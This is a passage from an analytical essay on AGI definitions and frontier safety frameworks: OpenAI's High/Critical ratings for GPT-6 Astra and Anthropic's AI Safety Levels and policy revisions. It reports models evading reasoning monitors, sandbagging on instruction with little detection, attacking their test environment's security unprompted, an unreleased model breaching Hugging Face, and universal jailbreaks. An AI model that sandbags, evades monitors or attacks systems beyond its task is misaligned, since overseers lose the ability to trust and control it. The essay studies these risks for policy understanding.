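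Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to keep more of its revenue if AGI came early, and Microsoft stood to lose. An outside panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict of interest. The companies later replaced the technical judgement, which they might have disputed, with a date and a cap that anyone can check.

### Brockman's remark about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters "I think we're there" on AGI but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He is a little more guarded in Forlini's report, calling it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun and "reasonable" to name Astra as the first AGI. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual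 trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack article that Siegler quotes.

Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have triggered a review by the expert panel, with years of revenue sharing at stake. By September it would have changed nothing between the two companies, so Brockman risked nothing by making his claim, though he may well have believed it.

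His evidence included Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Astra scored 66% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an enhanced version, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ARC Prize Foundation, which uses the test to compare AI with people, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the test measures one part of general intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

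OpenAI restricted what customers could do with Astra because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI would presumably have done the same if Brockman had never mentioned AGI.

### Scoring a profile of abilities

Some researchers prefer to score a model's abilities one by one rather than debate whether it has passed a threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

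| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, mostly through gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A single level would not have shown that weakness, just as it does not show a model's particular strengths.

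Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that could not retain anything new between sessions could still earn points for speed and, in principle, score 90. Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the approach highly for its long-established tests and precise comparison group, but finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted should count.

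The scores are also of limited use for assessing risk because they stop at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has the full score of 10 for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems beyond any living mathematician would get the same score. Finding software flaws isn't on the list because Hendrycks and his colleagues chose abilities that educated people commonly have and left out specialist skills. Their profile is good for identifying what a model lacks, but it may not show a dangerous strength at all.

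DeepMind has also moved towards profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as attention and memory, and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Testers would give the same private, independently audited tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then plot the share of people that the system beat in each faculty.

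The paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems but no scores for real ones. Its researchers judged existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition, and were working with academics to build better ones.

Because the comparison group is new, the percentiles mean something different from those in "Levels of AGI". Suppose one adult in twenty can program. A system that programs slightly better than a complete beginner would beat about 95% of a representative sample of adults, but it might rank near the bottom among skilled programmers. A reader who assumed that "95th percentile" meant the same thing in both DeepMind papers would badly overestimate the system.

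Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, since that is what people use. They accept that a model's measured intelligence will then depend partly on the software around it, and the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that this effect can be large. They leave propensities out of the profile, although they consider them critical for deployment decisions. A profile could therefore show that a system outperforms nearly everyone on all ten faculties without showing how willing it is to take risks.

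### Influence on policy

Morris and her colleagues hoped that shared levels would give policymakers and regulators clear criteria, but the levels' demonstrable influence is mainly on other researchers. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety uses the term "Exceptional AGI", Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offered their generality scale as an alternative to the grid, and Burnell's group treats the levels as the first step towards its profiles. That is respectable influence for a research paper, but far less than that of the SAE levels, which determine what a carmaker must report after a crash.

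When Astra was released, US and EU officials relied on arrangements that, as The Next Web describes them, did not require anyone to decide whether the model was AGI. In the United States, developers could choose to let the government examine a model before release, and the director of the National Security Agency used a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the arrangement covered. The European Commission could evaluate a model already on the market if its documentation was insufficient or a scientific panel raised an alert.

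## OpenAI's High and Critical capability ratings

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings classify its most advanced models by the severe harm they could help cause. The ratings apply to specific dangerous abilities, which an overall AGI level can obscure, and OpenAI commits to safeguards for each rating. The company gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra on September 1, 2026, and released the model two days later.

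### What the two ratings mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the current definitions. It is a company policy on severe harm, meaning either the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could plausibly lead to such harm in ways that weren't possible with the tools of 2021. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

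| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal |
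| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model from theft. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only protection from theft.

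A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones.

OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The same rating could therefore require weaker safeguards after such a release than before it.

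To rate a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. It can add expert assessments, and the rating is a judgement based on all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without consulting the group.

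OpenAI writes the thresholds, assigns the rating and decides whether the safeguards are good enough for a model it hopes to sell. Outsiders also have trouble following who does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

### From four risk levels to two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model was to receive two scores in each area, one before safeguards and one after. In 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in its work, and changed what "high" and "critical" described.

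| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rating describes | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, before safeguards |
| Releasing a Critical model | Allowed if safeguards bring the risk down to medium or below | Allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model further | Allowed if safeguards bring the risk down to high or below | Halted until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards, then allowed with safeguards in place |
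| How OpenAI checks safeguards | Repeats the capability tests on the protected model | Assesses how well each safeguard works |

Neither version bans the release of a model just because it is rated Critical before safeguards. But the 2023 rule gave outsiders a clearer standard, because the model also had to be rated with its safeguards in place. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that "sufficiently minimize" is so vague that it could describe the right standard for any level of danger. OpenAI calls the old method of repeating the tests with safeguards flawed, and it has a point, because a model that refuses every dangerous request would score low even if an attacker who got around the refusals might still be able to use its full abilities.

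The definition of Critical in cybersecurity also became easier to meet. In 2023, the first of its two conditions required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any test could establish. In 2025, OpenAI changed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second condition, which covers novel attacks devised from a general goal, stayed the same.

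In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with new laws in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. On August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company still promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The September rating used the 2025 definition. On November 18, OpenAI set out safeguards for three stages (research, internal use and external release), according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

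### From the first warning to Critical

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its coming models were likely to reach High in cybersecurity. It based this on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could be High. It had given a similar warning about biology in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT Agent, its first High model in that area.

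GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists it before GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the first such release to February 2026.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High. Sol, the strongest, scored 96.7% on capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI had switched to 63 harder challenges, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, which rose from 27% to 76%.

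To test whether Sol should be rated Critical, OpenAI had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time. OpenAI reports that Sol found credible leads and built parts of attacks, but never a complete, working attack. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Sol 197 challenges involving real software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, though the network was simpler than a real one. These results support a rating of High but not Critical.

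That same month, OpenAI models in internal testing breached Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the breach involved an unreleased model more capable than Sol. The incident therefore mainly shows that ratings of released models reveal little about unreleased ones.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different unreleased model. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives no test scores. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

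OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on August 28. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Whether OpenAI honoured its commitment to halt depends on when it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard and on whether "cannot rule out" triggers the commitment at all, neither of which an outsider can easily determine.

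On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. On ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

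The strongest evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained unauthorised privileges on a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

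Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI identified only a browser and an operating system among its own targets. Another evaluator might reasonably have chosen High. OpenAI chose Critical even though it brought delays and extra costs, which is some evidence that the company took the framework seriously.

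### Did Critical change its meaning?

In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly", but OpenAI released a Critical model to the public nine months later.

The definition hadn't changed in between. Axios' description was misleading because it left out safeguards. It would have fit a model still rated Critical after safeguards under the 2023 rules, but OpenAI had replaced those rules eight months before the article. Under the 2025 rules, both High and Critical models are unsafe to release without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI may release either with such safeguards. The main additional requirements for Critical models concern their development.

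Still, the misreading is understandable, because readers can easily take "Critical" as a judgment about danger and a promise to halt development as a ban. In 2025, OpenAI had also changed what the rating describes, from risk to capability alone. A reader who relied on Axios might have concluded in September that OpenAI had broken its own rule, or that the rating couldn't be serious.

Astra might have passed under the 2023 rules too. In one of OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed only 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration attack, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. Under the 2023 framework, restricting a model to trusted users could count as a safeguard. But OpenAI would have had to conclude that the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and outsiders can't be sure it would have.

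### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI argues that a dangerous capability need not pose a high risk of severe harm if the safeguards are strong enough. It had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack important systems, and against Astra attacking something without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection against criminals. It trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs separate systems that can block answers, looks for suspicious accounts, and reserves more advanced cybersecurity work for approved users. In tests with prompts designed to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests and Sol refused 59%. These tests did not include the other layers.

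An attacker usually needs many successful requests. Suppose an attack requires 50 forbidden answers, and half of all attempts succeed. The attacker can expect about 50 refusals along the way, each giving OpenAI a chance to notice and ban the account. But a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works on many forbidden requests, could remove most of those chances. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more.

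Astra's results were better than Sol's. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. These results are good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than Sol, but they can't show how many jailbreaks remain.

OpenAI also tested how often Astra would attack without being asked. It gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Neither model had its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the figures don't show what customers would see.

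The monitoring is harder to rely on. OpenAI checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but the *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI also warns that harm can occur before a monitor intervenes. The case for release therefore depends heavily on Astra behaving as well in ordinary use as it did in tests. It may well do so, but the public can't determine that from a Critical rating.

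### "Treated as High"

OpenAI often writes that it is "treating" a model as High, which can mean that it lacks firm proof either way. For Astra's biology rating, for example, OpenAI ran four tests of whether the model could help with laboratory work. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated what the model would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer.

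| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two tests outright, failed one, and passed a fourth only if its refusals counted as correct. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High capability, though laboratory studies with people might lead it to reconsider.

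This policy is sensible, since wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous usually does much less harm than the opposite mistake. But it makes the label less informative. If a company treats a model as High whenever there is at least a one-in-five chance that it has crossed the threshold, the label means only that the chance is between 20% and 100%. People who read "High" as a finding that the model can help a novice make a weapon will sometimes be wrong, even though the company has followed its own rules.

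The cybersecurity rating has the opposite problem, because High covers models with very different abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol are both rated High, but Sol, which came five months later, solved nearly all of a set of challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had mostly failed. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each release even though the rating stayed the same, so it was using much more information than others could get from the rating.

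### How well the ratings track danger

These ratings correspond more closely to dangerous capability than the four types of AI, the autonomy levels or the AGI levels do. OpenAI tests for particular abilities and rates each area separately, so Astra could be rated Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in self-improvement.

The ratings are much less useful for comparing the risk from two released models. Astra has a higher cybersecurity rating than Sol, and it was better at refusing harmful requests and less inclined to attack without permission, but it was harder to monitor. Which model is more likely to cause severe harm depends on the combined effect of these differences, and on how many people use each model and what they use it for. OpenAI considers such factors when it assesses safeguards, but they don't change the rating.

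The tests could also become less trustworthy as models improve, because a low rating is only reassuring if the model was trying, and that is becoming harder to check. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. The experiment doesn't show that Astra did so during its real assessments.

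OpenAI has also left some dangers out. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, because it couldn't study them fully without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and society-wide measures would handle it better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and pointed to the old Critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model that writes good campaign leaflets, but much weaker for one at the old Critical level, which the company had described in 2023 as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

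## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are numbered sets of safeguards for its Claude models. Anthropic introduced them in September 2023 as a ladder for classifying models, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI still rates its models High or Critical, but Anthropic no longer defines levels for future models. Since February 2026, it has published written arguments about how risky its models are. Its reasons for the change are useful evidence about ladders in general because Anthropic has experience building and using one.

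### The 2023 ladder

Anthropic (2023) modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous biological materials. Just as laboratories need stricter precautions for more dangerous germs, more capable AI models would need tighter security and firmer controls on their use.

| Level | Models that belonged there | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
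| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low-level ability to act autonomously | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, and intensive testing by experts before release |
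| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It put Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought that other companies' leading models probably belonged there too.

The levels measured risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model could therefore move to a lower level if defences improved or dangerous information became widely available. Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's level merely because rivals offered equally dangerous models, since that could start a race to the bottom.

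The policy also covered unreleased models, because one might be stolen or escape during internal use. If Anthropic couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level, it would pause training or delay release. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature in its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

Anthropic saw that the biosafety comparison was imperfect. Scientists can study the germs at the highest biosafety levels before writing the rules, but nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model. The company therefore planned to define each level shortly before it was needed, which it likened to "building the airplane while flying it". A model's abilities can also change more easily than a germ's. Anthropic would count a model as ASL-3 if it could gain the dangerous abilities through extra training or tools costing less than 1% of its original training.

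### One name for two things

In the first policy, "ASL-3" could mean a set of safeguards or a class of models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the term referred mainly to the safeguards, as with biosafety levels, but that it was "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-3 if its capabilities required those safeguards. Anthropic was less careful in the main text, where it defined ASL-2 as models that did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe.

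A company may put ASL-3 safeguards around a model as a precaution, without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The model is then at ASL-3 in its safeguards but may be at ASL-2 in its capabilities. Someone who hears "ASL-3 model" can't tell whether the label refers to dangerous capabilities or to stronger safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic separated its safeguards from the dangerous abilities they address. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines the ASL standards as technical and operational measures and lists the dangerous abilities separately as "capability thresholds". According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this let the company match safeguards to particular abilities. For example, the company could give a model that was good at biology stronger protection against misuse in biology without moving the whole model into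 a new class.

The same revision showed that thresholds can change. Under the 2023 rules, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own would have been rated ASL-3. From October 2024, that ability would lead only to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that it did not require ASL-3.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to write the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It had found that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It had just split its AI research threshold into one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. It had also added a threshold for substantially helping a moderately resourced state develop weapons. A model won't necessarily reach these thresholds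 in a particular order, so a single level for the whole model could hide a dangerous capability, as an overall AGI level can.

### ASL-3 in use

Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for some of its models in May 2025. The most visible were classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts them among the scheme's successes. The company says that the need to meet the standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that the cost was reasonable.

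Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to get past the safeguards with a widely shared trick than to obtain a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument is fair for this particular danger, but Anthropic is under little outside constraint if it can loosen a standard in the month when it first has to meet it.

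The label also does not guarantee that the safeguards work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company then revised its view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### The zone of ambiguity

The hardest problem was telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be fairly clear, but several models came close to one and no test was conclusive. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example.

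Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they lacked the knowledge to be of much help to someone making a weapon. But passing doesn't prove that the models are dangerous, because making a weapon also requires practical skill and materials, and many steps can go wrong.

Anthropic therefore looked for stronger evidence and supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Proof that the tested model was dangerous would still be useful, since its successors are probably at least as capable, but proof that it was harmless would be weak evidence that they are too.

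Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, contains similarly mixed results. The model nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences, and it helped people write better laboratory procedures for a difficult but already published virus. In another trial, biologists with doctorates used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, but every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold for known weapons but applied the safeguards anyway.

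OpenAI takes the same precaution when it "treats" a model as High, and it works reasonably well inside one company. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. But a company's decision to be careful because it was unsure turned out to be a weak argument for restricting a whole industry.

Thresholds for AI research also became less clear. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged on its policy updates page that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Despite its judgment, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

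### From levels to arguments

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3 keeps capability thresholds but no longer sets out a ladder of future safeguards. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is not significantly more likely as a result. Anthropic still uses "ASL" for safeguards already in place, but considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

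Anthropic recommends these arguments for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet that standard if others don't. It reasons that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It would still delay its work in some cases, such as if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It lists its own plans separately, and these include keeping protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3.

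Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, see the removal of the general pause commitment as a real loss, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny, while publishing a report that admits to high risk may not. But the commitment was weaker than many people thought. From the second version of the policy on, a clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

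Williams and Freund also describe an incentive that could affect any ladder whose levels carry serious consequences. Because crossing a threshold could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Separating the measurement from these consequences may lead companies to report more honestly, but it also makes the result much less binding. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer a policy with openly stated limits to one that a company won't follow.

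The remaining thresholds have kept changing. The threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so models are effectively scaled up ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

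In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if progress stays steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting it. Anthropic made this choice because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which the company concedes has been difficult to define.

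Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons after a model arguably met it. The April version covered AI that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic recognised that, read very literally, this already included Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make people more productive. It considered this a fault in the wording, and in May it rewrote the threshold to require a model that could replace scarce, world-class expertise. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but because Anthropic both writes the rule and builds the models, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or adjusting the rule for its own convenience.

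### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of these abilities. Instead, it gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, so they could use the model for defence.

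According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's overall conclusion under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low.

| Threshold in the policy | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Unclear whether crossed; with safeguards, risk "very low but not negligible" |
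| Helping to make new chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed; risk low even if released to everyone, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Applies to this model; risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automating research and development | Not crossed, though with less confidence than for any earlier model |

The table has no row for cyberattacks, and neither does the one in July's version 3.4 of the policy. OpenAI makes cybersecurity one of its three tracked areas. Hacking could still matter under Anthropic's scheme if, for instance, a misaligned model used it for sabotage, but no threshold covers a person who uses a model to break into computers.

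Earlier versions of the policy mentioned cyber threats. In 2023 Anthropic named them, alongside chemical and biological weapons, as an example of misuse. Williams and Freund note that the company later listed cyber operations as a capability it was actively assessing, but never as a formal category, and that version 3 removed the references without explanation. Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

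Critics were alarmed that Anthropic had dropped cyber threats from its main safety policy just as it was finishing a model that it would later consider too dangerous to release because of its hacking abilities. They argued that the policy missed the most important danger and left the public to rely on the good judgement of Anthropic's leaders. The dates alone don't show that the company knew about these abilities when it changed the policy. It reports seeing early signs of very strong general capabilities during training, but doesn't say when it discovered that the model was good at hacking.

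Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was never meant to cover every serious harm. Anthropic now reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other harms through its usage rules and separate compliance documents. Williams and Freund suspect that Anthropic dropped cyber operations from the policy because it thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company also withheld the model even though no rule required it to.

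The reply is consistent, but it depends on a narrower meaning of "catastrophic" than Anthropic used in 2023. Suppose criminals used a model to shut down hospitals and payment systems, causing $200 billion in damage. That would have been a catastrophe under the first policy. It would also count under Anthropic's legal-compliance definition, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Under the current policy, it would count only if it fundamentally destabilised global systems. "Catastrophic risks remain low" may therefore be correct under the current policy and still mislead most readers about what would happen if anyone could buy the model.

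In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay of Mythos among costly steps the company had taken for safety, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. The Mythos decision supports both points, since Anthropic gave up sales and could act on a danger that its policy didn't list. But the same flexibility would have allowed Anthropic to release the model.

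### Influence on other companies and on laws

Anthropic says its policy has influenced other companies and governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, some companies built similar classifiers against biological weapons, and the ideas helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund similarly say that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, that 11 others have followed, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation.

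The GovAI account is better evidence than Anthropic's own, but neither shows how much would have happened without Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its policy followed proposals from governments in Britain, the EU and the United States, as well as an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models, were developing. Other developers could have drawn on the same sources.

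The numbered levels don't seem to have spread as far as the idea of publishing a framework. OpenAI has its own ratings, and the laws that Anthropic cites require developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic also acknowledges that its thresholds did little to create agreement about AI's dangers and that government action has been slow. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied the original commitments may use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own.

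### Whether arguments do better

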